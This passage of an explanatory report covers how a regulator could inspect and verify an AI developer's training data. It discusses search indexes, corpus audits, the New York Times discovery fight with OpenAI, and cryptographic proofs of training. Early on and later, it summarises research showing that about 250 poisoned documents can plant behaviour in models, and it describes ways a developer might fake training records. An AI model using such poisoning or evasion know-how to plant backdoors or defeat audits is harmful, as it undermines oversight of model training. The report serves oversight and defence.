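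The row for 250 matters to an inspector because so few documents can be enough to change a model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), by researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reports that 250 harmful documents planted in training data compromised models of every size tested. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The result also doesn't show that 250 copies of the leaflet would teach a model the wrong dose, since they would compete with every page that gives the right one.

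China's 10% software check would draw about 25 of the 250 documents, and almost certainly at least one. But a keyword list can't flag a wrong dose, because 50 mg is the right dose of many other drugs. Even if the software flagged all 25, they would not visibly change a pass rate calculated over a billion documents. An inspector who cares about rare material therefore has to ask for the failed items as well as the pass rate.

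A regulator needs far fewer samples if it knows where to look. If all 250 documents are among a million pages from health websites, about 12,000 random draws from those pages are enough. This is a good reason for a regulator to demand a detailed list of sources.

The inspector also has to decide whether to sample documents or tokens. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) found that the longest document in two well-known corpora, The Pile and RedPajama, was an encyclopedia of more than 28 million tokens, and that the same corpora had thousands of documents containing only blank space. Sampling by document gives the encyclopedia the same chance of selection as a blank document. Drawing tokens at random and reading the text around each one corrects for length. The sample should also come from the mix the developer trained on, with repeated documents counted as often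 as they appeared in training, rather than from the larger pool the developer started with.

### How to search trillions of words

A computer can look for a phrase by reading the corpus from beginning to end. Reading the 130 terabytes of the DeepSeek corpus from a disk that delivers 1.2 gigabytes a second would take about 30 hours, or one hour if the office spreads the data over 30 disks. A single pass can look for thousands of phrases at once, so an office with a fixed list of phrases may not need anything more elaborate. But investigators often choose the next phrase based on what the last search found, and each new search would take another 30 hours on one disk.

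An index removes the need to reread everything. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, used a kind called a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For a corpus of just seven words, "take 50 mg daily take 5 mg", the list looks like this:

| Place in the list | Starts at word | Text from there on |
| --- | --- | --- |
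| 1 | 6 | 5 mg |
| 2 | 2 | 50 mg daily take 5 mg |
| 3 | 4 | daily take 5 mg |
| 4 | 7 | mg |
| 5 | 3 | mg daily take 5 mg |
| 6 | 5 | take 5 mg |
| 7 | 1 | take 50 mg daily take 5 mg |

Passages that begin with the same words end up next to each other. To count "mg", a program finds the first and last entries that begin with it, at places 4 and 5, and gets two. It finds each entry by repeatedly checking the middle of the list and discarding the half that can't contain it. For a trillion tokens, each search takes about 40 steps. The index stores only the middle column, because the program can look up the text in the corpus itself.

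Infini-gram needs seven bytes per token, two for the token and five for its entry in the list. The team indexed 1.4 trillion tokens in about two days on one machine with 128 processors, using 10 terabytes of disk. After that, counting a phrase took less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long or common it was. At the same rates, DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens would need about 230 terabytes and 47 days on one machine, or two days on 24 machines.

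Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a newer version, *Infini-gram mini*, which is slower but takes up less space. It compresses the text and the index together to 44% of the original text's size. They indexed 46 terabytes in 50 days on a single machine, and they estimate that indexing all of Common Crawl, about a petabyte, would take 1,200 machine-days. Counting the occurrences of a short phrase takes up to 0.4 seconds, and counting those of a 1,000-character passage takes up to 25 seconds.

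The compression also makes it impractical for an inspector to search for documents that contain two separate phrases, such as the name of the medicine in the title and "50 mg" three paragraphs later. The original Infini-gram can handle such queries. So can Elasticsearch, the search engine that Elazar and colleagues used, but its index takes up about twice as much space as the text.

Sampling and searching a corpus costs far less than training a large model, so a developer could hardly claim that its corpus is too big to search. Narrowing down the results can be harder. A search for "50 mg" alone would return an enormous number of pages about other drugs.

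An inspector can also start from an answer and work back to the data. OLMoTrace finds passages in an OLMo model's answer that also occur word for word in the training data, including the post-training data. It keeps the passages that are long and contain rare words, because a common phrase such as "on the other hand" doesn't point to any particular source. Then it retrieves up to ten documents for each passage and ranks them by how well they match the conversation. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer of 458 tokens, on a machine with 64 processors, no graphics chips and 40 terabytes of fast disk. Disk speed limits how fast it runs, because each token of the answer requires 960 separate reads from the index and the text.

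In one example, a model correctly solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition, and OLMoTrace found a line of the model's working word for word in the post-training data. An inspector who had indexed only the pre-training text could have missed this match.

If a model gave the dose as 50 mg and repeated the leaflet's clumsy sentence, OLMoTrace would probably find the leaflet. It is less reliable for ordinary wording. Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate the results for 98 conversations, and it rated the top document relevant in 63% of them. They also warn against assuming that a matching document caused the answer. The model may have learned the dose from another document that words it differently, and the match would then show only that the leaflet was in the corpus.

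### What audits of open corpora found

The creators of large public corpora typically described how they built them but not what was in them. Elazar and colleagues ran sixteen analyses on ten such corpora, totaling more than 35 terabytes. Some were simple counts, such as the number of documents from each website. In others, the researchers searched for toxic language, personal information and copies of test questions, and found large amounts of each.

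They also found that about half the documents in RedPajama, a corpus built to reproduce Meta's Llama, were duplicates. The researchers computed a hash for every document, a short code that serves as a fingerprint, and looked for matches. A copy that differs by a single character gets a different hash, so the count leaves out near-copies and the real amount of repetition is probably higher. In the leaflet's case, one withdrawn page may have reached the model many times.

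In C4, another public corpus, the largest website contributed less than 0.05% of the pages, so a list of the few largest sources would cover almost none of the corpus.

Xu and colleagues used their index to look for test questions in the corpus, because training on the answers can inflate a model's score. They cut each question into overlapping strings of 50 characters, one starting at each word, and calculated what share of the strings occurred anywhere in the corpus. If the share was at least 80%, they called the question "dirty". In DCLM-baseline, a public training corpus of 17 terabytes, 27.7% of the questions they sampled from MMLU, a common test of general knowledge, were dirty, as were 40.1% of the passages from SQuAD, a reading test. They found no dirty questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a much newer test, in any of the four corpora they compared.

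A language model then classified the matching documents. For DCLM-baseline, it classified 82.6% of the dirty questions as appearing with the correct answer in the test's own format, and 1% as false matches, which tend to happen with very short questions. These results are strong evidence about the corpora but weaker evidence about any given model, because a developer may have removed the questions before training.

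The same method would not distinguish the faulty leaflet from the corrected one. A leaflet of 3,000 tokens has about 2,250 words and yields about as many strings, of which only eight or nine contain the dose. The corrected leaflet would match all the others, so the two would be rated more than 99% identical. To find the faulty version, an inspector has to search for a string that contains the wrong number, such as "daily dose is 50 mg".

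The best-known audit of this kind examined LAION-5B, a public data set of links to billions of captioned images. The image generator Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of it. David Thiel, who worked on the audit at the Stanford Internet Observatory, told Tech Policy Press that it started with a tip from an outside party who had noticed problematic content in the data and couldn't get anyone to act.

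*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* lists several methods that the researchers combined to find child sexual abuse material (CSAM). They used ordinary hashes to find exact copies of known abuse images. They also used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that computes perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when somebody resizes or recompresses a picture. The service could scan an image from its web address. Hashes can find only images that somebody has already identified, so the researchers also ran classifiers and searched for images similar to the ones they had found.

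404 Media reported that they found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside parties validated 1,008. If the data set has about five billion entries, the suspected instances make up less than one in a million. A random sample of 4,000 would have had about a 1 in 400 chance of including one of them, and these images alone would not have pushed the data set below China's 96% pass mark. The search succeeded because somebody had already warned of the problem and a database of known images existed. No such database exists for faulty drug leaflets, although a medicines regulator could build one from its own recall notices.

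LAION's developers had already tried to filter out such material, according to Fortune (2023). LAION took the data set offline after the audit, and 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024) reports that it later republished the data set with thousands of links removed. The removal protects future models but doesn't change those already trained on the old version. An audit done earlier can stop a model from being released. Fortune notes that Google decided in 2022 not to release its image generator Imagen to the public after an audit of a LAION data set had turned up pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes.

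### What a search misses

If the index is complete, a count of zero shows that the exact phrase does not appear in the indexed files. But the developer may have trained on different files, and even the right files may contain the information in a form that the search doesn't match.

Small differences in wording or formatting can make a search miss a passage. Xu and colleagues point out that their search is case-sensitive and finds only exact matches, so "50 mg", "50mg" and "fifty milligrams" are three different searches. This is a minor problem, because each search takes seconds and a program can try hundreds of variants. Scanning errors and line breaks in the middle of a sentence are harder to anticipate. Searching for shorter phrases helps, because there are fewer places where the text could differ, but it also returns more irrelevant pages.

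Rewording is a more serious problem. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables and functions, a change that doesn't affect how the program works. For snippets of seven tokens, OLMoTrace beat a rival method called HST, because snippets that short rarely contain a renamed item. For snippets longer than 15 tokens, it trailed HST by 29.7 to 45.3 points on a scale where 100 means that the true source always ranks first. Each new name interrupts the match and leaves only short fragments, which many other programs share. These were preliminary experiments on code, but prose should cause the same problem, since a patient who describes the leaflet from memory changes far more than a few names.

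A translated leaflet may share only the brand name and the number with the original. An inspector can search for documents in any language that contain both, if the index allows combined queries and the brand name is the same abroad.

The inspector can instead search by meaning. A small neural network turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar embeddings, often even across languages, so the inspector looks for the passages whose embeddings are closest to the leaflet's. The computation is large but feasible. A network with 100 million weights would need about 7 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations to process 33 trillion tokens, which would take very roughly a year on one modern AI chip or less than a day on a thousand.

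A bigger difficulty is that networks of this kind barely distinguish a leaflet that gives the dose as 50 mg from one that gives 5 mg, so the corrected leaflet and many other pages about the medicine would appear alongside the faulty one. The inspector would have to filter the results, for example by keeping only those with a "50" near the drug's name. A search by meaning also ranks every passage in the corpus by similarity, so the inspector has to stop reading somewhere. Finding nothing among the first thousand results is therefore weaker evidence than a count of zero from an exact search.

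Text written by other models combines these problems. If a teacher model learned the wrong dose and then wrote a million practice questions about medicines, the new model's corpus could contain the dose without any sentence from the leaflet. In 2023, Elazar and colleagues reported that synthetic text was common in the corpora they examined. A search for the drug's name and the number might still find the dose. But in some controlled experiments, models have picked up traits from a teacher's text that looked harmless, and no word search would reveal those traits. The inspector would have to ask which models produced the synthetic data and then examine what those models were trained on.

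Reinforcement learning leaves even less to search. The problems, and often an answer key, exist before training, so an index can include them, as OLMoTrace's does for the published data. The model's attempts at the problems may amount to far more text, but they survive only if the developer saved them. The same is true of the text that DeepSeek's final model wrote for its own training.

The wrong dose could enter at this stage through an answer key that contains just "50" for a question about the medicine. Training would then reward the model whenever it gave the wrong dose, but a search for the leaflet's sentences, or even for "50 mg", would find nothing. To catch this, the inspector needs the answer keys, the scoring programs and the logged attempts with their scores, and should search for questions that name the drug instead of for the leaflet's text.

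## The inspection of OpenAI's training data in the New York copyright case

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using millions of its articles to train language models. Other news publishers brought similar suits, and a federal court in Manhattan now handles them together. Before an American civil trial, each side must give the other relevant evidence in a process called discovery. This gave the publishers' experts access to OpenAI's training data, so the case gives a regulator some idea of what to expect from an inspection.

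Nearly all public information about the inspection comes from the two sides' accounts, and much of the testimony is redacted. The judges have made only a few findings.

### The sandbox

The Times sent its first requests on 23 February 2024. It asked for documents about the use of its articles in training or fine-tuning, and for a list of every item in the training data. According to a motion the publishers filed two years later (News Plaintiffs, 2026), OpenAI offered to let them inspect whatever pre-training data for ChatGPT's models it could locate "after a reasonable search". The offer did not include the fine-tuning data.

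At a hearing on 12 September 2024, OpenAI told the court that it did "not currently have tools to search" the data sets efficiently, and that searching would take either side a very long time. It proposed a single room in San Francisco, which the parties call the sandbox, where the publishers' experts could search the data on laptops that OpenAI supplied. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles discovery in the case, asked why it would be more efficient for the publishers to search. She then ordered OpenAI to set up the room.

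OpenAI may have had no general search tool at the time, but it could probably have built one fairly quickly. Infini-gram, also from 2024, indexed more than a trillion tokens in days. OpenAI's corpus was presumably larger and spread over many data sets in different formats. That would have added work, but probably not the months that the parties spent negotiating.

The publishers complained to the court on 2 November 2024 that they had faced nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week of the inspection. They alleged that OpenAI had refused to install some of the software they had sent in advance and had shut down searches that were still running. On 20 November they reported that OpenAI's engineers had erased all the publishers' programs and search results from one of the machines set aside for the inspection.

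OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* gives a different account of the erasure. It says the Times asked for a change to the machine's setup, which wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive where the Times had wrongly stored its searches. OpenAI says that "no actual data was lost" and that the Times only had to run the searches again. The two accounts are compatible on the main point, that the publishers lost stored work, but differ on whose fault it was. An inspector could avoid this dispute by copying the results each day to a machine that the developer doesn't control.

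After the erasure, the publishers argued that OpenAI was in the best position to search its own data. The two sides then spent another three months negotiating which searches OpenAI would run. Having OpenAI run the searches saved the experts from traveling to San Francisco, but the publishers had to trust OpenAI to report the results accurately.

### Project Giraffe

The publishers now allege that OpenAI had already done much of this work before they sued. They first saw the name "Giraffe" in June 2024, in a list of search terms attached to an email from OpenAI. When they asked about it in early 2025, OpenAI answered that the Giraffe tool they had identified didn't work in a way that matched their request. The publishers say that in June 2025, nine months after the hearing, OpenAI gave them some results of its searches for their content.

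They learned more by questioning Vincent Monaco, the employee who testified on OpenAI's behalf. Judge Wang found that OpenAI's objections and Monaco's answers had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning at his first session, in January 2026. According to a press report that Currier posted on a copyright blog, the judge also found him badly underprepared, ordered three and a half more hours of questioning, and put off deciding whether to penalize OpenAI. The second session took place on 8 April 2026.

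The publishers asked for sanctions on 9 July. They allege that in May 2022, before ChatGPT existed, OpenAI began work that produced a filter to stop models from reproducing copyrighted text. They say that for this project OpenAI built tools to search its training data for the publishers' articles, then kept the Times articles that a model was likely to reproduce and dropped the others from the resulting data sets. They attribute this to Monaco's testimony, but the public version is largely redacted (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), so a reader can't check how much of the corpus the searches covered.

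If the allegation is right, an inspector could ask for the list of text that the filter checks against before asking for any new search of the training data. A developer that blocks its model from repeating protected text needs some record of that text, and one way to make the record is to search the training data.

OpenAI had probably searched some of its training data for Times articles by September 2024. The project's name appears in an OpenAI email from that June, and OpenAI later handed over results. It is harder to tell from the public record whether OpenAI misled the court. Its statement was about searching efficiently, and a tool that finds one newspaper's articles in selected data sets may not be able to search the whole corpus efficiently. One of its lawyers told the court that the Giraffe evaluations addressed "a different question", though a closely related one. Even if OpenAI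 did not mislead the court, it could have told the publishers in 2024 what it had already searched.

An OpenAI spokesperson called the accusations "blatantly false" on the day of the filing, according to the Associated Press's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). The company replied in court in mid-August. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused the publishers of seeking an "end run around proving their case" and cited the "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" it had spent producing evidence. OpenAI described the conduct at issue as routine in heavily litigated cases, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026).

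The motion was still pending in early September 2026, according to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication. OpenAI's own timeline of the case runs to the end of October and lists no ruling, but this is weak evidence that there wasn't one, because OpenAI chooses what to include. A regulator would probably learn little about the corpus from a ruling, because most of the penalties the publishers want concern ChatGPT's conversation logs, and they ask only for money for the time they lost in the sandbox.

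Legal privilege is another obstacle, because a company in the United States can often withhold analysis it prepared for its lawyers. The publishers asked for Giraffe evaluations OpenAI had made after the lawsuits began, or at least a list of the ones it was withholding as privileged. The court refused, though it left them free to ask again. A regulator could meet the same objection if a developer's lawyers had commissioned a search. But privilege doesn't protect the underlying files, so an inspector with access to the corpus could repeat the search.

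### What the inspection established

On 4 September 2026, both sides asked the presiding judge, Sidney Stein, to decide the main issues without a trial. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that its pre-training data included news articles. Some came from a filtered version of Common Crawl, and others from data sets that OpenAI built from other websites. OpenAI describes the articles as part of a broad collection of web pages and still refers to its "alleged use" of the works in the lawsuit.

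The publishers are suing over more than 10.8 million works. PPC Land reports, citing OpenAI's brief, that the publishers' experts contend that OpenAI used 6.3 million of them in training. OpenAI argues that there is no evidence it copied the other 4.5 million. The 6.3 million figure is the opinion of one side's experts, which OpenAI quotes because it helps its argument, and not a court finding. But it shows that an inspection can lead to claims about particular articles rather than just "some news articles".

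The 4.5 million articles are harder to interpret. OpenAI may never have collected them, or its filters may have removed them. They may also have been in data that the experts didn't search, or in copies too different from the originals to count as matches.

The experts had to decide how closely a text must match an article to count as a copy. The Times and the Daily News group seek judgment only on articles for which at least 80% of the three-word sequences appear in OpenAI's copy and the two texts share a run of 16 words. A 600-word article has 598 three-word sequences, and changing one word breaks up to three of them. A copy with 39 scattered one-word changes could therefore pass, provided that 16 words in a row remained unchanged. The publishers leave articles that miss either threshold to a jury.

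This test suits copyright, where an article with a few words altered is still a copy, but it would be useless for the drug leaflet. Before comparing texts, the experts removed quotations and every character that isn't a letter. "50 mg" and "5 mg" would both become "mg", so the test couldn't distinguish the faulty leaflet from the corrected one if they differed only in the dose.

Some of the evidence came from records of how OpenAI got its data. According to PPC Land, OpenAI obtained the New York Times Annotated Corpus from the Linguistic Data Consortium under a licence limited to non-commercial research and similar uses. The corpus contains more than 1.8 million articles, nearly everything the newspaper published between January 1987 and June 2007. An inspector who found the licence would know where to look for these articles without running a search, although OpenAI might have filtered some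 of them out before training.

Internal emails can also contain evidence that a search of the training data would not find. Digiday's *Paywall violation 'eviscerates' fair use defense* reports on a batch of emails that the court unsealed in September 2026. In one, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that its models were "particularly good at predicting text of news articles". This is evidence about what the models contain as well as what OpenAI trained them on. But it is only weak evidence that they contain any particular article, because a model can also predict news well by learning how journalists write.

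### How privacy protection can break a search

The publishers also wanted ChatGPT's conversation logs, to see how often it repeated their articles to users. They asked for 120 million conversations and accepted a sample of 20 million. In December 2025, OpenAI delivered the sample after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, or almost a thousand per conversation. Judge Wang said at a hearing that the redactions had made the data "unusable". OpenAI provided a version with fewer redactions in January 2026, but the publishers say it still hid some of their names and web domains and hampered their searches.

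OpenAI says it was removing personal and other private information. That is a legitimate concern, since people tell chatbots about their health and marriages. But a search for an exact phrase will miss it if the tool has blanked out even one word. If OpenAI's expert searched the redacted text, his count of 24 word-for-word copies in the sample could be too low. The publishers' experts reported similarly low rates.

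A regulator should expect the same problem with a training corpus, which is full of names. If the developer masks the names first and the software mistakes a medicine's brand name for a person's, a search for the leaflet will find nothing. It would be better to search the unmasked text on a secure machine and mask only the results. OpenAI suggested something similar for the logs. It told the court in a letter that it had offered to find potentially relevant conversations by matching short sequences of words, and to make those available (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would have run that search itself, but a regulator's own staff could do it under a duty of confidentiality.

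### The Tremblay order

While the New York publishers were negotiating searches, a court in California ordered OpenAI to produce a complete data set. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a group of authors had asked for all of "English Colang", which OpenAI had used to train GPT-4. OpenAI offered only the documents of 20,000 words or more. According to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025), the company argued that handing over everything would be burdensome and would put the data on a less secure system. The court's order, dated 27 January 2025, required the data in its original form, under a security protocol.

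OpenAI's cut-off would have included most novels in full but excluded short stories, novels that a website had split into chapters, nearly every news article, and the drug leaflet.

The authors' lawyers were to receive a copy of the data set, while the New York publishers had to work on OpenAI's machines. Someone who holds a copy can build an index, choose the software and keep the results, and the developer cannot interrupt a search. But handing over a copy increases the risk of leaks, which the California court took seriously enough to seal even the data set's size. The order covered only one data set, so the authors could still miss a book that OpenAI had stored in another.

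Courts have not always been willing to order access to raw training data. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another authors' case, the court let the plaintiffs have additional data sets connected with fine-tuning but found that producing the raw data would be too burdensome because of its size. An inspector without the raw data can't see what the developer's filters removed.

An inspection order can also come too late, after the developer has deleted data. In November 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI's in-house lawyers to share their internal messages about training data sets the company had deleted, Law360 reports. The authors in the New York litigation planned to accuse OpenAI of destroying evidence about books, according to the publishers' motion. A regulator that expects to inspect a corpus should therefore order the developer to preserve it before discussing how the inspection will work.

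### What a regulator would have had

The publishers could ask only for evidence relevant to their claims, whereas the AI Office can ask about anything it needs to assess compliance with the Act. It could have asked in its first letter which searches OpenAI had run on its training data and with what tools, and it could fine the company for a false answer. But the publishers also asked broad questions, a judge could also punish false answers, and by the publishers' account it still took two years to get the facts. The Office's power to demand the same access to a model as the developer's own employees might help more, if that includes the tools they use to search the data. An inspector with those tools could have looked for Giraffe without knowing its name.

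A regulator would also have lacked some of the publishers' advantages. The publishers owned the articles they were looking for and had clean copies of millions of them, whereas a regulator looking for dangerous material often won't know its wording. The publishers could question OpenAI's witness under oath, and when he was badly prepared, the judge ordered him to testify again. Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act don't provide for that kind of questioning.

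The publishers also had more money and staff for the dispute than the AI Office has. Before asking for sanctions, they had gone through at least fourteen motions, eleven hearings and six settlement conferences, and had made many trips to San Francisco. The office's small unit, which has dozens of developers to supervise, would struggle to do the same for one.

Searching the files in the room could not show the publishers, or a regulator in their place, whether those files were the ones used to train the models. OpenAI chose which data to load onto the machines. If it had left out a data set, by mistake or on purpose, every search would still have run normally, and the publishers would have counted the missing articles as absent from the training data.

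## Proving that the data shown is the data used

If a developer deleted the withdrawn leaflet from its files the day before the inspectors arrived, every search for it would correctly find nothing. To rule this out, a regulator needs evidence that the finished weights were produced from exactly the files it is shown.

A regulator could train the model again on the files and check whether the same weights come out. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) reject this test as too expensive, because a government that ran it for every model would spend as much on computing as all the developers combined. They look for cheaper evidence and call any procedure that provides it a Proof-of-Training-Data.

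Proofs of training data build on proof-of-learning, a 2021 method for settling who owns a model. The owner saves checkpoints throughout training, which a thief who stole only the finished weights doesn't have. A verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training from the first and checks whether it produces the second. Other researchers soon found ways to fake the records. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) points out that a regulator's task is harder still, because a developer with something to hide has the true records to work from and may be willing to spend more on a false set than the original training cost.

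### How the check works

In the scheme of Choi and colleagues, the developer hashes every document before training. As in the search for duplicates, the hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the document does. With the kind of hash used here, nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same hash. A developer can therefore publish a hash today, keep the file secret and show later that the file hasn't changed.

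Training involves chance in two places: the weights start at random values, and the documents come in a shuffled order. A program generates both from a starting number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same result. Under the scheme, the developer can't choose the seed freely but has to compute it from the data:

seed = hash(hash of document 1, hash of document 2, …, hash of the last document, a number the developer picks)

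The last number is short and lets the developer run several experiments on the same data. If the developer later drops the leaflet from the list, the seed, the starting weights and the order of all the documents change, so the checkpoints from the real run no longer fit the list. The scheme also stops a developer from designing documents that push the weights towards a particular result, because the developer must fix the data before knowing what the weights will be when each document is used.

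During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals, as large developers do anyway. Afterwards it gives the verifier a training transcript, which consists of the data, the code and settings, and the checkpoints. The verifier recomputes the seed and confirms that it leads to the first checkpoint and the claimed order. Then it retrains a few segments, each running from one checkpoint to the next, and compares the results:

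error = distance between retrained and reported weights ÷ average distance the weights moved in the two versions of the segment

A large error suggests that the developer did something else in that segment.

Retraining takes too much compute to do for every segment, so Choi and colleagues add a test that needs less, based on overfitting. Just after training on a document, a model predicts it better than similar text that the developer held back. The verifier takes the average penalty on the held-back text and subtracts the penalty on the document. In an accurate transcript, this gap jumps at the first checkpoint after the document's segment and then slowly shrinks. If the developer made up the checkpoint or skipped the document, there is usually no jump. A single document can be misleading, so the verifier checks many from each segment.

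The test requires running the model but not training it. The verifier computes four sets of penalties, each on 1% of the data, and each set takes about a third as much compute as training on the same text. The total is about 1.3% of the compute used in the original run, not counting any retraining.

### What the experiments caught

Choi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights on 8.8 billion tokens of web text, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They then faked the records in several ways:

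| What the developer does | What the verifier sees |
| --- | --- |
| Joins two training runs and reports them as one | The weights jump at the join, and the overfitting to earlier data abruptly disappears |
| Makes up checkpoints by blending two real ones | No overfitting to the claimed data, even with only 1% of it tested |
| Skips 5%, 50% or 95% of the declared data | Less overfitting than in an honest segment |
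| Adds undeclared data to one segment | Normal overfitting, but the weights move unusually far and retraining gives a different result |

The last experiment added either 50% more web text or 5% more data in the form of program code. Retraining detected both additions, but the overfitting test could not detect either, because the verifier can't test for text it doesn't know about.

They also looked for the overfitting pattern in three Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. Pythia's developer, EleutherAI, had published the exact order of the training data. The pattern was clearer in the larger models, which is encouraging because DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1,600 times as many weights as the largest Pythia model tested. It was weaker near the end of training, when each step changes the weights less.

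### Why one leaflet could still slip through

Retraining a few random segments will probably reveal undeclared data that a developer adds throughout training, but it can miss a modest amount added in only a few segments. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect copyright violations or a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that somebody plants with a small amount of data. They say small direct changes to the weights, or combinations of the tricks they tested, might also go undetected.

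Suppose DeepSeek had saved 1,000 checkpoints while training on its 33 trillion tokens. Retraining ten of the segments between checkpoints would take about 1% of the original computation and have a 1% chance of including the segment with the leaflet. Even in that segment, the leaflet's 3,000 tokens would be one part in 11 million, so its effect would almost certainly be too small to notice.

The verifier can't require an exact match, because AI chips do not repeat calculations exactly. A computer rounds after every addition, so the total depends slightly on the order in which it adds the numbers. The chips split long sums among many processors, and the order can vary from run to run. Two runs on the same data therefore gradually diverge, even when nobody cheats. The verifier has to accept any result that is close enough, so small changes can go undetected.

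The method is more useful for showing that the declared corpus is roughly right. If OpenAI had left a large data set out of the sandbox in the New York case, and its models had trained on that data set throughout, retraining a few segments would probably have exposed the omission.

The seed must also come from data that exists before training. Choi and colleagues therefore exclude reinforcement learning. The text that DeepSeek's final model wrote for its own training would raise the same problem. If the data arrives in large batches, the developer can compute a new seed for each batch before using it.

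### Checking the records without revealing them

A verifier following this method sees the developer's data, code and weights, which developers regard as trade secrets. Shavit proposes a way to keep them from the verifier. The developer first gives the verifier only hashes of the transcript. The two sides then agree on a trusted cluster, a group of chips with no outside connection or permanent storage. The verifier chooses segments to check, and the developer loads the real data and checkpoints onto the cluster. A program there confirms that they match the hashes, retrains the segments and reports a pass or a fail.

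The cluster can also run programs that check the data against agreed rules. A regulator could use such a program to search for "daily dose is 50 mg" and receive only the number of matches. The regulator might even find the leaflet from the list of hashes alone, by hashing its own copy and looking for a match. But this would work only if the developer had hashed the leaflet as a separate document with exactly the same characters, and cleaning a web page usually changes some of them.

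The developer could still present an accurate transcript of the wrong training run. Shavit proposes that AI chips save the weights in their memory at random moments and log a hash of them. Each chip holds only a slice of a large model's weights, and an inspector who finds a hash on a chip can demand the transcript of the run that produced that slice. Governments would keep a register of who owns which chips so that inspectors could choose some at random.

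Larger training runs are easier to catch because they use more chips or take longer. Shavit considers an owner with 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, each logging a hash about once every ten days. Inspectors would need to examine about 3,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run the size of Google's PaLM, a 2022 language model. For a run 50 times larger, 60 chips would be enough.

This design has several unsolved problems. Many older chips lack the necessary security features. The chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knows of no straightforward way to distinguish this work from training. The scheme depends on a reliable test for false transcripts, but Choi and colleagues describe the tests they published later that year as "not provably robust".

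### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that somebody carried out a stated computation correctly, without revealing the secret inputs. For training, the proof would show that a given program, starting from certain weights and using the data with a certain hash, produced the finished model. The regulator wouldn't need to retrain anything or see the data.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how such proofs work for neural networks. The developer writes the computation as a set of equations and publishes a commitment, which works like a hash, to the values in them, including the weights, the data and the intermediate results.

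Most of the computation in training is multiplying large tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a long sum. The verifier can check a sum of about a billion terms in 30 rounds. In each round it sends a random number, and the developer replies with a short formula that must agree with its previous reply. A developer that starts with a false total has to keep giving false replies to stay consistent, and the last one will almost certainly fail a check against the commitment.

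A proof of the complete training run would cover every step, so training on even one undeclared leaflet would make the statement false. This is a major advantage over retraining a few segments. However, the regulator would have only a hash of the corpus and would need a second proof or a trusted cluster to find out whether the corpus contains the leaflet.

The difficulty is the amount of computation needed to produce the proof. According to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the first practical proofs of training came in 2023 and covered a simple statistical model with about a thousand weights. A 2024 system called Kaizen proved the training of an image network with 10 million weights, but needed almost 15 minutes per training step.

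Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, were able to prove training steps for language models with 13 billion weights by using LoRA, a fine-tuning method that takes less computation. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Proving one step on a single training example took 2 to 4 minutes on one NVIDIA A100 chip, plus 3 to 9 minutes to produce the commitments. Checking the proof took less than 4 seconds.

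According to Xia and colleagues, proving such a step takes about 1,000 times as long as carrying it out, and their survey lists no proof of training for a larger language model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has more than 120 times as many weights. If a frontier training run takes three months, proving it at that ratio would occupy the same hardware for 250 years. That is probably an underestimate, because *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) estimates that proving changes to all the weights takes about ten times as many equations as proving changes to a small added set.

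Proofs of fine-tuning are much closer to practical use. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, proving one step on 2,048 tokens took 17 seconds with the smaller of two settings, so proving 10,000 steps would take about two days. The system combined the 10,000 proofs into one that a laptop could check in well under a second. Xia and colleagues note that the paper doesn't report the model's size, which makes these times hard to compare with those of Liao and colleagues.

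The systems that Xia and colleagues measured also replace the usual rounded decimals with whole numbers. This makes the calculation exactly repeatable, but the developer would have to train the model with whole numbers too. Otherwise the proof would apply to a slightly different computation from the one that produced the model.

Liang and colleagues call proving the full training of a large language model "prohibitively expensive" and instead prove what penalty the finished model gives a text. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the text, then proves the penalty. They estimate from measurements of the separate operations that this takes about two minutes for a model with 13 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens. A regulator could use this method to test the leaflet on a secret model. A low penalty would suggest that the leaflet was in the corpus, and many membership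 inference tests rely on this clue, but the proof doesn't cover the training data.

### Hardware that signs what it runs

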